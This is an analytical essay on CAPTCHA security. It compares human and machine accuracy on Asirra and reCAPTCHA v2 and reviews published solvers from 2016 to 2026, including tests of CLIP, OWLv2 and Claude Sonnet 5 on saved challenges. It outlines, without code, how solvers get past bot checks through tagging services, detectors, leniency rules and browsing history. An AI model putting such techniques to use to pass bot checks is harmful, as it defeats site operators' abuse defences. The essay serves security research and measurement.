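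By the time the contest closed in February 2014, such a score was no longer suspicious. Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9%, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). Sermanet used OverFeat, a program for convolutional networks. The second-placed entry also appears to have used features from a convolutional network.

Results like this soon took very little work. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* describes running 25,000 of the photographs through a ready-made network, which took 23 minutes to turn each one into a list of features. A simple statistical classifier then trained on three-quarters of them in 36 seconds and correctly classified 98.89% of the rest. That score would have earned second place, although the test photographs were not the ones Kaggle had used.

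Microsoft has since closed Asirra. In September 2014 a contributor to a W3C mailing list on web accessibility was already calling it an "older project". Microsoft still offers the photographs as a download for training and testing classifiers.

### People and programs under the same rules

Sermanet's 98.9% is for single photographs, while the people's 99.6% is for two leniently scored challenges, so the figures don't show that people were still slightly ahead. The table applies the same scoring to people and classifiers. Its last two columns are calculated from the first, assuming independent mistakes, and the last column uses the rule that apparently produced the 99.6%.

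| | Single photographs | One challenge, strict scoring | Up to two challenges, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the designers expected | 60% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Colour and texture (2008) | 82.7% | 10% | 26% |
| Face shape (2012) | 92.9% | 42% | 80% |
| Winning network (2014) | 98.9% | 88% | 99.8% |
| People (2007) | 98.5% | 83% | 99.6% |

The network scores higher than people in every column, but its lead is too small to prove much. On single photographs the lead is 0.4 points, and the people saw different pictures from the same source and had no particular reason to concentrate. It is safer to conclude that the network was about as accurate as people.

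People's lead over programs on Asirra in 2007 came almost entirely from being better at recognising cats and dogs, and it disappeared when programs learned to do the same. On a photograph cut into squares, a person may also do better than a program by guessing correctly whether the service counts a square containing only a sliver of tyre. Asirra gave people no such advantage, because the category was obvious and the labels came from the shelters.

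Asirra's designers could not have restored people's advantage by adding more photographs to each challenge. When people were still better than classifiers at single photographs, a longer challenge would have widened the gap. With 24 photographs, people would pass 69% of the time and Golle's classifier 1%. But the winning network was better than people at single photographs, so a longer challenge would lower people's pass rate more than the network's, which would be 77% with 24 photographs.

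## The 2023 table that set bots against 1,400 people

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) includes a table comparing people with bots on six kinds of CAPTCHA. The researchers measured only the people and took every figure for bots from earlier papers. They wrote that bots can outperform people, and that the bots' accuracy "substantially exceeds" the human range they observed. The table is the usual source for the claim that bots now beat people. The security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the paper in a post titled *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs* (2023), and UC Irvine's *New Findings on CAPTCHAs Attract Worldwide Attention* (2023) describes the paper's press coverage.

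### How the study worked

The researchers looked at the 200 most popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. They chose ten CAPTCHAs to test. Four came from reCAPTCHA v2 and its rival hCaptcha, each at an easy and a hard setting. Three used distorted text, two were picture games from Arkose Labs, and one was a sliding puzzle from Geetest. In the main study, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers solved all ten. Another 400 did so in a follow-up study of why people quit, for a total of 1,400 people and 14,000 CAPTCHAs.

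Half of the main group knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs. The other half thought the study was about creating accounts. They filled in ten sign-up forms with made-up details, and a CAPTCHA appeared each time they pressed "submit".

All the image CAPTCHAs came unmodified from the live services. This made the test realistic, but the researchers could not control what each person saw or record their choices in detail. Participants could not move on until they had solved the CAPTCHA in front of them, so everyone who finished the study had a session pass rate of 100%, and the human accuracies in the table must measure something else. The researchers don't define accuracy for image CAPTCHAs, but they mention that Geetest and Arkose provide no accuracy information, which implies that Google and hCaptcha do. The figures are probably the share of submitted answers that the service accepted, which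 is how the same group calculated accuracy in a later study.

| CAPTCHA | People: accuracy | People: seconds | Bots: accuracy | Bots: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA (click) | 71–85% | 3.1–4.9 | 100% | 1.4 |
| reCAPTCHA (images) | 81% | 15–26 | 85% | 17.5 |
| hCaptcha | 71–81% | 18–32 | 98% | 14.9 |
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15.3 | 99.8% | under 1 |
| Geetest | not available | 28–30 | 96% | 5.3 |
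| Arkose | not available | 18–42 | not available | not available |

Only the first four rows compare accuracy.

### The click that nobody can get wrong

reCAPTCHA v2 begins with a box labelled "I'm not a robot". When a visitor ticks it, Google either lets them through or shows them pictures. The table gives people an accuracy of 71–85% on this step, although it is hard to see how anyone could tick a box incorrectly.

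Elsewhere in the paper, the same two numbers are the shares of participants who only had to click: 85% at the easy setting and 71% at the hard setting. The "accuracy" is therefore the share of people whom Google let through without showing them pictures. A later study by members of the group gives the formula explicitly, as the number of sessions without a picture challenge divided by the total number of sessions.

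"Accuracy" was 14 points lower at the hard setting because Google asked for more evidence more readily, not because the click was harder. People took about as long to click at either setting. A person who then gets a picture challenge hasn't made a mistake, and may go on to solve it at the first attempt.

The bots' 100% comes from the 2016 work of Sivakorn and colleagues, who got past this step by satisfying Google's background checks on the visitor's browser. The row therefore compares two outcomes of Google's risk assessment, not how well people and programs recognise images.

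### Agreement on distorted text

The researchers downloaded 1,000 distorted-text images and showed each one to three people. They had no reference answers, so the 50–84% in the table measures agreement among those three people. Agreement was lowest for characters partly covered by lines or shapes and highest for plain characters.

| Kind of text | Agreement, case counts | Agreement, case ignored |
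|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 93% |
| Partly covered | 50% | 73% |
| Moving | 62% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 85% |

Ignoring case raises average agreement by 20 points, so much of the apparent human error was disagreement about capitals. Searles and colleagues suspect that participants weren't paying attention to case. These participants would have passed on a website that ignores case. The 99.8% figure for bots does count case, but it comes from Goodfellow and colleagues' network, which had learned from millions of examples that case mattered.

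It is also unclear how to convert this agreement into accuracy. The researchers say they measured agreement "between any two or more participants". Taken literally, this means an image counts if at least two of its three readers typed the same string. If each reader is right with probability *p*, and wrong answers never match, the probability of this is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An agreement of 84% would then mean each reader is right 75% of the time. If all three readers had to agree, it would mean each is right 94% of the time.

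The distinction matters for the researchers' comparison with a 2010 study by Bursztein and colleagues. In that study, all three workers agreed on 71% of images, and two of the three agreed on another 23%. The researchers consider the 71% in line with their own 75%, the average of their results with case (65%) and without it (85%). But at least two workers agreed on 94% of the 2010 images, well above either 2023 result. The newer images may have been harder, or the workers less careful.

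The bots' figures in the row come from two different programs. The accuracy is from Goodfellow and colleagues' network, and the time of under a second is from a solver in a 2020 paper. Neither program was tested on the 1,000 images that people read.

### Where the hCaptcha figure comes from

hCaptcha asks visitors to pick the photographs that match a description, usually from a set of nine. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* describes how two researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a solver for it. They collected 5,000 challenges in mid-2020 and found only nine kinds of object in them. A public collection called OpenImages already had labelled photographs of all nine, so they trained a small classifier on 45,000 of those and didn't need to label any pictures from hCaptcha. The solver ran with 2 GB of memory and no graphics processor.

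It passed 259 of 270 live challenges, or 95.93%, in an average of 18.76 seconds. The table lists 98% and 14.9 seconds. Those figures match a side experiment that replaced the researchers' classifier with Microsoft's commercial image-recognition service and passed 98 of 100 challenges in an average of 14.93 seconds. Amazon's service passed 92 and Google's 96, so the table shows the best result of four. The mismatch matters little because, with so few challenges, 98% isn't reliably better than 95.93%.

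The difficulty setting matters more. On their own website, the researchers used the solver to try to register 400 accounts at hCaptcha's moderate setting and 400 at its difficult setting. It succeeded 369 times (92.25%) at the moderate setting and 354 times (88.5%) at the difficult one. People scored 81.4% at the easy setting and 70.6% at the hard one. The solver's lead at the hard setting is therefore about 18 points, rather than the 27 points implied by the table's 98%.

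hCaptcha also accepted some wrong answers. In a manual test with single challenges, it passed 73.5% of answers that had at most one wrong picture added and 71.5% of those with one right picture missing. This helps explain how a classifier that labelled only about 88% of its test photographs correctly could pass so often. If 88% were its tile accuracy, it would get every tile right in 32% of nine-tile challenges. Accepting 72% of answers with a single error would raise its pass rate to about 60%. The rest of the difference presumably arises because confusing two kinds of object does no harm when the challenge asks for a third, and because hCaptcha's photographs may have been easier than those in the test.

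People presumably benefited from the same leniency, but they may have faced a longer test. According to Searles and colleagues, the hard setting brought either harder pictures or more rounds. If the accuracy counts whole tests, and people passed each round 81.4% of the time, as on the easy setting, they would pass two rounds in a row 66% of the time. A second round in about seven out of ten tests would then explain the entire drop to 70.6%, even if the pictures were no harder.

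In The Record's *Cloudflare says new hCaptcha bypass doesn't impact its implementation* (2021), an hCaptcha spokesperson responded to the attack by saying that the service frequently changed its types of challenge. This is another reason for caution, because the people in the 2023 study may have seen quite different pictures from the solver's nine categories. The spokesperson also said that the free version doesn't always stop visitors it has identified as bots if their answers are correct. This helps in measuring recognition, because fewer of the solver's failures will be refusals unrelated to its answers.

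### Where the reCAPTCHA image figure comes from

The table's figures for reCAPTCHA images, 85% in 17.5 seconds, come from *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, 2021). They match only the solver's results on tests with a fixed set of tiles, 84.74% in 17.47 seconds. They leave out the tests in which a new picture replaces each one clicked, where the solver passed 71.26%. Across both kinds, it passed 83.25% in an average of 19.93 seconds.

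Google decided which variant each participant in the 2023 study got, so the bots' overall 83.25% is the fairer comparison with people's 81%. Judging by the share of participants who were shown pictures, only about 130 people in the main study saw them at the easy setting and 280 at the hard one. These samples give the human figure a margin of error of three or four points, so the gap of about two points could be due to chance.

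The two figures also measure different things. The solver's figure is the share of sessions it passed, and a session can include more than one puzzle. On fixed grids, it passed 84.74% of sessions, and 80.81% of those passes took only one puzzle, so it passed on the first puzzle in 68% of sessions. Its accuracy on first puzzles was at least that high, and probably higher, since Google sometimes asks for several puzzles in a row whatever the answers. If people's 81% is the share of single answers accepted, it could be higher or lower than the solver's figure on the same measure.

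Hossen and colleagues also made a more direct comparison by sending 500 reCAPTCHA challenges to each of five paid services staffed by people. The services' success rates ranged from 67.2% to 98.2%. They averaged 85.4%, slightly above the solver's rate, so the services differed from one another far more than their average differed from the solver.

### How the setting and dropout affect the human figures

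In the 2023 study, people in the account-creation group took 26.7% longer on average to solve CAPTCHAs than people who knew that was their task. At reCAPTCHA's easy setting, the click took the account-creation group 4.9 seconds, compared with 3.1 for the other group. The account-creation group also had more work to do and received different pay, so the account-creation context may not be the only cause of the difference.

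Searles and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two groups. At reCAPTCHA's easy setting, Google showed pictures to 17.2% of the people who knew about the CAPTCHAs and 8.9% of those creating accounts. About two-thirds of the people whose answers produced the 81% figure were therefore in the less realistic setting. If thinking about a form makes people careless with the pictures, 81% overstates their accuracy in ordinary web use.

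The researchers hadn't recorded how many people began the main study, so they ran the follow-up to find out how many give up. Of the 574 people who started the follow-up, 174 (30%) quit.

| Task and pay | Started | Quit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs only, $0.30 | 122 | 22 | 18% |
| CAPTCHAs only, $0.60 | 132 | 32 | 24% |
| Account creation, $0.75 | 181 | 81 | 45% |
| Account creation, $1.50 | 139 | 39 | 28% |

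The researchers state that people creating accounts were 120% more likely to quit. They compared the number of quitters, 120 against 54, without adjusting for the larger number of people who started creating accounts. Of those who started, 37.5% and 21.3% quit, so people creating accounts were about 76% more likely to quit.

Dropout would make people look more accurate than they are if those who struggle leave first. The table reduces this problem by including answers from people who later quit. But someone who leaves on seeing a puzzle submits no answer to count, and 53 of the 320 people who started the account-creation task left at the first CAPTCHA. If the 70% who stay have an accuracy of 81%, and the others would have managed 60%, accuracy for everyone would be about 75%. If people left only because they were tired of filling in forms, their absence would hardly affect the result. The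 researchers can't tell which case applies, so they limit their results to people who are willing to solve CAPTCHAs.

### The same CAPTCHA at a university

In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik studied unpaid people who didn't know they were taking part. Anyone taking a first course at UC Irvine's School of Information and Computer Sciences has to create an account with the school. For about 13 months in 2022 and 2023, the school's account-creation and password-reset forms included reCAPTCHA v2 at its easy setting. Visitors had to log in to the university's network first, so the team could be confident that they were people. The researchers collected 9,141 usable solving times, nearly all from 3,625 identified participants, and emailed everyone about the study afterwards.

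Google's records cover 9,538 sessions. In 7,629 of them, the visitor passed without seeing any pictures. The records also list 1,890 passed picture challenges, 143 failed ones and 19 failed sessions. The researchers calculate an image accuracy of 1,890 ÷ (1,890 + 143), or 93%, compared with 81% for the Mechanical Turk workers and 85% for bots.

The students were also faster, taking about 10 seconds when they got pictures, while the workers took 16 to 26 seconds at the same setting. Most of the students were young and used to computers, and the researchers knew when they chose them that they would give an optimistic picture of CAPTCHA use. The students also needed the account, so they couldn't realistically quit. Google may have given them easier pictures, since Hossen and colleagues report that it tends to give harder challenges to visitors who haven't used its services before. The study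 can't separate these explanations, but it shows that the first study's 81% is not a fixed limit on human ability.

In the records, the sessions without pictures, the passed challenges and the failed sessions add up to exactly 9,538, so each session was apparently counted once. If all 19 failed sessions involved pictures, people passed 1,890 of 1,909 picture sessions, or 99%.

| Who answered reCAPTCHA's pictures | What the figure counts | Success |
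|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | Probably single answers | 81–82% |
| University visitors | Single answers | 93% |
| University visitors | Sessions with pictures | 99% |
| Five paid solving services | Sessions | 67–98% |
| Solver of Hossen and colleagues | Sessions with pictures | 83% |

When both figures count sessions, the university's visitors are 16 points ahead of the solver. The visitors answered different pictures at least two years after the solver did, so this comparison doesn't settle who is better either. But it shows how much the result depends on which people researchers test and what they count.

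### What the table supports

The table is good evidence that these CAPTCHAs don't keep programs out. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* cites two limits on how often programs should succeed, and the looser one is only 0.6%. A solver that passes 83% of the time far exceeds both, whether or not people do better. Searles and colleagues concluded from the university study that reCAPTCHA v2 offers no real security, even though people did better than the solver on pictures in their own figures.

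The table's evidence that programs are more accurate than people is strongest for hCaptcha, where the solver keeps a large lead even at the hard setting, although that comparison is fair only if the pictures were about equally hard. For distorted text, the gap between 99.8% and even the highest agreement suggests that a specially trained network is more accurate than paid readers, but the table can't show by how much. The table doesn't establish a winner on reCAPTCHA's images, and the click row doesn't belong in the comparison.

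The table also can't show which pictures people or programs got wrong. Nobody recorded whether the participants' mistakes came from blurred photographs, boundary tiles or disagreement with the service's reference answers. In *Exploring User Interaction with Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles (2024) built an imitation of reCAPTCHA v2 that records how people select individual pictures, to study their choices in more detail.

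## Trained classifiers on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, 2016 to 2024

The 2023 table's figures for programs on reCAPTCHA v2 came from solvers built about four years apart, and Google had changed the pictures in between. The best-known solvers of 2016, 2020 and 2024 had reported success rates of 71%, 83% and 100%. Each rate measures something different, so the rise is weaker evidence of better image recognition than it appears.

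### 2016: matching tags to a keyword

In 2016 a reCAPTCHA challenge showed a sample picture, usually with a keyword such as "wine", and nine small candidate pictures, of which two or three matched. Most keywords were kinds of food or drink. Sivakorn and colleagues sent each picture to Clarifai, a commercial service that returns 20 descriptive tags per picture, instead of training a network themselves. For a glass of red wine, the tags included "merlot", "glassware" and "party".

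The solver selected a picture if one of its tags matched the keyword, and discarded it if a tag matched another keyword that reCAPTCHA used. A small program that had learned which tags tend to accompany which keywords then picked the most likely of the remaining pictures.

The solver always chose three pictures, because reCAPTCHA accepted an answer with one wrong picture added to the correct ones. About 74% of challenges had exactly two correct pictures, so the third choice usually did no harm. On these challenges, a program guessing at random would pass 8.3% of the time by choosing three of the nine pictures, but only 2.8% of the time by choosing two.

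On 700 saved challenges, the solver picked exactly the right pictures in 40.2% at best, but would have passed about 67% under the lenient rule. On the live service, it passed 70.78% of 2,235 challenges. Some of the improvement came because Google reused pictures and the solver could look them up in a collection of 3,000 that the researchers had labelled by hand. It found only 385 candidate pictures there, fewer than one for every five challenges, so the collection can't have helped much.

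The researchers also sent these 700 challenges to a paid solving service, which allows a direct comparison with people. The service's staff matched the reference answers exactly on 36.9% of the challenges, or 42% excluding the 88 that timed out. The program was about level with them on exact answers, even though it always picked two pictures in that test and so failed every challenge with three correct ones. Under the lenient rule, the program scored 67% and the staff 46%, but much of that lead came from the program always adding a spare picture. The researchers noted that the staff might become more accurate as they got used to this kind of CAPTCHA.

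The same method passed 83.5% of 200 Facebook challenges, each of which showed twelve pictures and had the same leniency. Sivakorn and colleagues attribute the higher score partly to Facebook's pictures being available at higher resolution, which made the tags more accurate. They also note that Facebook's wrong options were unrelated to the right ones, whereas reCAPTCHA mixed pictures of one kind of food with pictures of other food. Google removed the sample picture and the leniency after the researchers reported their results.

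### 2020: street scenes defeat the classifiers

By 2019, Google was using photographs of street scenes. Hossen and colleagues collected 10,385 challenges that year and found only 19 kinds of object in them. Buses, traffic lights, crosswalks, cars and fire hydrants accounted for more than three-quarters of the challenges.

The researchers first tried the 2016 approach on 100 live challenges per image-tagging service. This time they solved 27 with Clarifai's tags, 19 with Google's, 34 with Microsoft's and 47 with Amazon's. They also trained their own classifier on more than 98,000 images of 18 kinds of object, and it solved 21 of 100 challenges.

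Hossen and colleagues examined the failures by hand and found two main causes. The first was that many tiles contained several objects, whereas the pictures of 2016 had usually shown a single object against a plain background. A tile might contain a crosswalk, a car and a traffic light, and the tags would name everything except the crosswalk. The second cause was boundary tiles. Hossen and colleagues concluded that both problems hurt their own classifier at least as much as the tagging services.

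A detector can handle both problems because it searches the whole photograph and can find a car and a crosswalk in the same part of it. But ready-made detectors from Google, Microsoft and Amazon solved 31 to 38 challenges out of 100, no better than the tagging services. The researchers' own detector passed 656 of 788 tests, or 83.25%.

The researchers attribute the difference to training on the kinds of object reCAPTCHA uses. One of their two networks learned to recognize eight of these from a large public collection. The other learned eleven, ten of which the first had not, from about 6,900 images, including 2,100 from reCAPTCHA. Their classifier was also trained on the right objects but solved only 21%, so the high score required both a detector and suitable training.

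Google's tolerance of mistakes explains little of the 83.25% success rate. When the researchers deliberately submitted answers with one or two mistakes to challenges that replace each picture after it is clicked, Google accepted at most 3 of 50 answers for any pattern of mistakes. Google occasionally accepted answers with one mistake on websites that had chosen the easiest setting.

Even a detector trained on the right object can miss many examples of it. *Evaluating Google's reCAPTCHA v2 Security Through Single-Category Object Detection* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a newer detector trained only on cars. On 1,132 reCAPTCHA images, 96.8% of the objects it marked were cars, but it found only 57% of the cars. If a challenge had three tiles with one car each, it would find all three about 19% of the time.

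Google had also begun to use noisy, blurry and distorted photographs. Hossen and colleagues' solver encountered 1,048 images, of which 52 were extremely noisy. These 52 contained 203 target objects, and the detector found 114 of them (56%). Adding blurred and noisy copies to the training images raised this to 149 (73%). Further training on 500 distorted reCAPTCHA pictures raised it to 167 (82%), although the number of objects given the wrong label also rose, from 1 to 13. The researchers didn't test people on these images, so their results can't show whether the distortion hindered programs more than people.

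### 2024: a classifier trained on reCAPTCHA's own tiles

Plesner and colleagues went back to a classifier, but only for challenges made of separate photographs. For challenges that cut one photograph into sixteen squares, they used a ready-made model that traces outlines. Their classifier therefore didn't have to judge each square, which a classifier used on every kind of challenge has to do.

The researchers further trained YOLOv8, a fast, general-purpose image network, on about 14,000 labelled images. A public collection of reCAPTCHA pictures supplied 11,774 of them, and the solver gathered the rest while running. A network produced initial labels for the new pictures, which the researchers then checked and corrected. This saves time, but people may accept a doubtful label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so some reference answers may be biased towards the network's output.

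The trained network assigns a probability to each of 13 classes. The most likely class was correct for 82.4% of test images (top-1 accuracy), and the correct class was among the five most likely for 99.5% (top-5 accuracy). Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure here, because five classes picked at random from the 13 would include the correct one 38% of the time.

Neither figure exactly matches how the solver chooses tiles. It selects a tile if the wanted class has a probability above 0.2, and since the probabilities add up to 1, at most four classes can pass that threshold. The relevant measure is how often the right class passes. Plesner and colleagues don't report this, but it should fall between 82.4% and 99.5%.

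The network did best on fire hydrants (100%) and buses (97%), and Plesner and colleagues single out cars as a source of confusion. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested the published network again on images it had not trained on. They found a top-1 accuracy of 83.1% on twelve of the classes, close to the original result. Their figures by class show where it goes wrong:

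| Class | Pictures of this class labelled correctly | Pictures given this label that belong to the class |
|---|---|---|
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 96.1% |
| Bus | 97.3% | 84.7% |
| Crosswalk | 90.5% | 85.9% |
| Bicycle | 89.2% | 81.5% |
| Car | 77.0% | 41.0% |
| Motorcycle | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| None of the named objects | 66.2% | 45.0% |

The network mistook 15% of motorcycles for bicycles. Salman and Bicakci blame the similar shapes and a shortage of motorcycle examples. The training images they counted included 726 bicycles but only 27 motorcycles.

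The low figure for cars may instead reflect how the test was scored. The network labelled about 140 pictures "car", but that was the reference answer for fewer than 60 of them. Each picture had only one reference answer, for its main object, and street photographs of bridges or crosswalks often include traffic. The test also contained 28 taxis, for which the network had no label. Many of the answers counted as errors may therefore have correctly identified a car. Salman and Bicakci warn that their test penalises a network for naming a real but secondary object.

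The low threshold helps with such pictures, since the solver can select the same tile when asked for "crosswalks" or for "cars". It can also cause mistakes. If the network gives a motorcycle 0.6 for "bicycle" and 0.3 for "motorcycle", the solver will correctly select it in a motorcycle challenge but also select it in a bicycle challenge, where it is wrong.

### How an 82.4% classifier "solves 100%"

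If the solver's accuracy on each tile were 82.4%, it would get all nine tiles right in only 17.5% of challenges. Its tile accuracy on live challenges is probably much higher, because it only has to decide whether each tile shows the wanted object. Salman and Bicakci add that the tiles without that object in live challenges usually show something clearly different.

Their own solver shows roughly how large this effect is. It combines Plesner and colleagues' network with a vision-language model that takes over when the network's confidence is low. It chose the right label for 85.4% of test pictures but solved 181 of 206 live puzzles (87.9%) at the first attempt. On nine-tile grids with strict marking, that success rate would require a tile accuracy of about 98.6%.

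The rest of the gap to 100% is because Plesner and colleagues report the share of sessions their solver passed, not the share of challenges it solved. In their final set-up, sessions took 2.71 challenges on average and 8 at most. In an earlier set-up, the solver also passed all 100 sessions, but they took 19 challenges on average, and one took 91.

The solver could also skip classes it didn't recognise. Its outline-tracing model covered only nine of the 13 classes, so when a cut-up photograph came with one of the other four, the solver took another challenge. By skipping, a solver can reach 100% even if it can't find stairs. Plesner and colleagues mention stairs as a missing class. Salman and Bicakci list the skipped classes as boats, taxis, tractors and stairs, but the first three aren't among the network's 13, so the two accounts don't fully agree.

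Plesner and colleagues compare their 100% with the 68–71% of earlier work. The 71% is the 70.78% from 2016, and the 68% apparently comes from a 2020 solver by Wang, Moh and Moh. Plesner's team also cites the paper by Hossen and colleagues but leaves its 83.25% out of the range.

The 2016 solver's 70.78% success rate is for single challenges with one answer each. With up to eight independent attempts, as many as the longest session in Plesner and colleagues' final set-up, it would have passed more than 99.9% of the time. If every session with the newer solver had ended at the first correct answer, its average of 2.71 challenges per session would mean that it solved 37% of challenges, a lower rate than the 2016 solver's.

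The 37% figure is almost certainly too low, because Google often asks for another challenge after a correct answer. Salman and Bicakci's solver got 88% of puzzles right on the first try but still needed about two puzzles per session. Without a challenge accuracy for Plesner and colleagues' solver, nobody can say how much better it recognised pictures than earlier solvers, which were also tested on different pictures and marked differently.

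| Solver | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sivakorn and colleagues, 2016 | One challenge accepted, with some mistakes forgiven | 70.78% of 2,235 |
| Hossen and colleagues, classifier | One live challenge passed | 21% of 100 |
| Hossen and colleagues, detector | One test passed, usually after a single puzzle | 83.25% of 788 |
| Plesner and colleagues, 2024 | One session passed, after any number of challenges | 100% |
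| Salman and Bicakci, 2026 | One puzzle accepted at the first attempt | 87.9% of 206 |
| Salman and Bicakci, 2026 | One session passed, after any number of puzzles | 100% of 100 |

The last two rows describe the same solver in the same sessions. The gap between the share of sessions passed and challenge accuracy can be much wider. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's solver passed 92.6% of sessions with a challenge accuracy of 58% at best. Passing also depends on more than recognition, because Google weighs a visitor's browsing history. Plesner and colleagues' solver needed an average of 2.71 challenges with a real user's history and 8.38 without it.

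### The bot and one person

Plesner and colleagues also had a person solve CAPTCHAs in the same browser set-up as the bot. The person needed an average of 3.50 challenges per session and the bot needed 2.71, though the median was 2 for both. The researchers concluded from a t-test (*p* = 0.11) that the difference was not significant and that "if anything bots are better than humans".

The *p*-value means that if the bot and the person really needed the same number of challenges on average, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 11% of such experiments. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if that figure is below 5%, so this result doesn't rule out chance. It also doesn't show that the bot and the person need the same number of challenges.

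The published gap of 0.79 challenges and test statistic of 1.63 give a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the gap) of 0.79 ÷ 1.63, or about 0.48. The 95% confidence interval then runs from the person needing about 0.2 fewer challenges than the bot to needing about 1.75 more. At the upper end, the person would need nearly two-thirds more challenges than the bot, so a large difference remains plausible.

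The experiment was also too small to detect a moderate difference reliably. Judging by the standard error, the bot and the person each completed about 50 sessions. If the true gap were 0.79, an experiment that size would find a significant difference only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 140 sessions each. To show that the bot and the person were equal for practical purposes, the researchers would have had to choose in advance a gap too small to matter, such as half a challenge, and then get a confidence interval entirely between −0.5 and 0.5.

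The study also had only one human subject. More sessions with that person would show how much one person's results vary, but not how much people differ from one another. The five paid services that Hossen and colleagues tested had success rates ranging from 67% to 98%, so a different subject might well have done better than the bot or much worse.

The person and the bot also got different kinds of challenge. Google gave the person mostly grids in which a new picture replaces each one clicked, and gave the bot mostly fixed grids and single photographs divided into squares. Hossen and colleagues' detector passed 71% of tests with replaced pictures and 85% of the others, so the mix of challenges can affect the result. The bot also skipped challenges it couldn't handle, and Plesner and colleagues don't explain whether these count towards its average or whether the person could skip too.

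The number of challenges is a poor measure of mistakes because Google must often have asked for more after a correct answer. If each session had ended with the first correct answer, an average of 3.50 would mean that the person solved 29% of challenges, far below the 81% measured for paid workers. The person also never got through in fewer than two challenges, while the bot sometimes needed only one. The experiment suggests that Google admitted this bot about as readily as this person, but it doesn't show which of them recognised the pictures better. A test of that would need both to answer the same saved challenges, as the 2016 solver and the paid service's staff did.

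## Tiles that contain only part of an object: a 2026 test on reCAPTCHA

In September 2026, Sivakorn and Gottlieb published a test in which several programs answered the same saved reCAPTCHA challenges. They collected 1,000 challenges from various websites, and a human annotator marked the correct tiles in each. Of these challenges, 662 showed nine separate photographs, and the other 338 showed one photograph divided into sixteen tiles. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the annotator's exactly.

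| Program | Kind of challenge | Challenges | Challenge accuracy | Implied tile accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Separate photographs | 662 | 58% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Separate photographs | 200 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CLIP | Cut-up photograph | 338 | 12.7% | 88% |
| OWLv2 | Cut-up photograph | 338 | 43.5% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Cut-up photograph | 200 | 50.5% | 96% |

The last column is the ninth or sixteenth root of the challenge accuracy, which assumes that mistakes on different tiles are independent. CLIP and Claude both did far worse on cut-up photographs, where objects often extend slightly into a neighbouring tile.

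### One score for a whole tile

CLIP gives each tile a single score, its similarity to the keyword minus its similarity to "something else". A car on a road scored 0.04, above the 0.01 threshold that worked best for the largest version of CLIP.

CLIP scores the tile as a whole, so a small part of a car has little effect on the score. Suppose a tile shows a road with only a car's bumper at the edge. An empty road scores slightly above zero, so the bumper tile will probably score between that and 0.04, close to the threshold. A small change in lighting or background could then determine whether the solver selects it.

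Larger versions of CLIP did only slightly better. The smallest, with 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), solved 52% of the separate-photograph challenges, and the largest, with 632 million, solved 58%. Sivakorn and Gottlieb describe this as a structural ceiling because, in their view, reCAPTCHA has unstated rules about how much of an object must be visible, and no threshold can correctly classify the tiles that show only a small part of one.

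Claude matched the annotator on 95.5% of a sample of the same challenges, which makes that explanation doubtful. Few, if any, of the challenges can have been impossible to answer as the annotator did, so most of CLIP's failures must have come from CLIP's own limits.

### From a rectangle to a set of tiles

For the cut-up photographs, Sivakorn and Gottlieb used OWLv2, a detector that can search a picture for any object named in words. They selected every tile that was at least 10% covered by a rectangle OWLv2 had drawn around an object.

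Suppose a rectangle reaches into three columns of tiles, spanning 70% of the first column's width, all of the second and 18% of the third. It also reaches into three rows, spanning 30%, 100% and 30% of their heights. The share of each tile that it covers is the product of the two figures:

| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 21% | 30% | 5.4% |
| Middle row | 70% | 100% | 18% |
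| Bottom row | 21% | 30% | 5.4% |

With a 10% cut-off, the solver selects seven tiles. At 5% it selects all nine, and at 20% only six. The detector finds the same object in the same place each time, but at most one of the three answers can match the annotator's. Sivakorn and Gottlieb found that 10% worked best overall.

Adding a program that traces the object's exact outline raised accuracy by only 1–2%, so loose rectangles explain few of the failures.

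Accuracy depended heavily on the object:

| Object | Challenges | OWLv2's challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles | 132 | 36% |
| Bicycles | 68 | 35% |
| Traffic lights | 49 | 65% |
| Buses | 33 | 73% |
| Crosswalks | 24 | 0% |
| Stairs | 21 | 62% |
| Fire hydrants, taxis and tractors | 11 | 64% |

OWLv2 never detected a crosswalk with enough confidence, which the researchers attribute to crosswalks being flat patterns on the ground. It often detects motorcycles and bicycles, but these have thin parts that stick out, and they often have riders. Choosing a separate threshold for each type of object improved accuracy by only 3–5%.

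The two kinds of challenge also used different objects, which distorts the comparison between them. Motorcycles made up 133 of the 1,000 challenges, and 132 of those used a cut-up photograph. Cars made up 119, none of which used a cut-up photograph. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from motorcycles being harder than cars in either format. Without motorcycles and bicycles, OWLv2 would have solved 55% of the cut-up photographs.

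### How close a failed answer can be

Claude solved only half of the photographs cut into sixteen tiles, where a single wrong tile fails the whole answer. Its implied accuracy on each tile was 96%, which is less than one mistake per photograph on average.

The larger grid explains little of Claude's drop from 95.5% to 50.5%. Claude would have solved 92% of the sixteen-tile challenges if it had judged their tiles as accurately as it judged separate photographs, so the tiles themselves must have been harder. OWLv2, however, solved fewer challenges than CLIP because it had to judge sixteen tiles instead of nine. Its implied accuracy per tile on cut-up photographs was slightly higher than CLIP's on separate ones.

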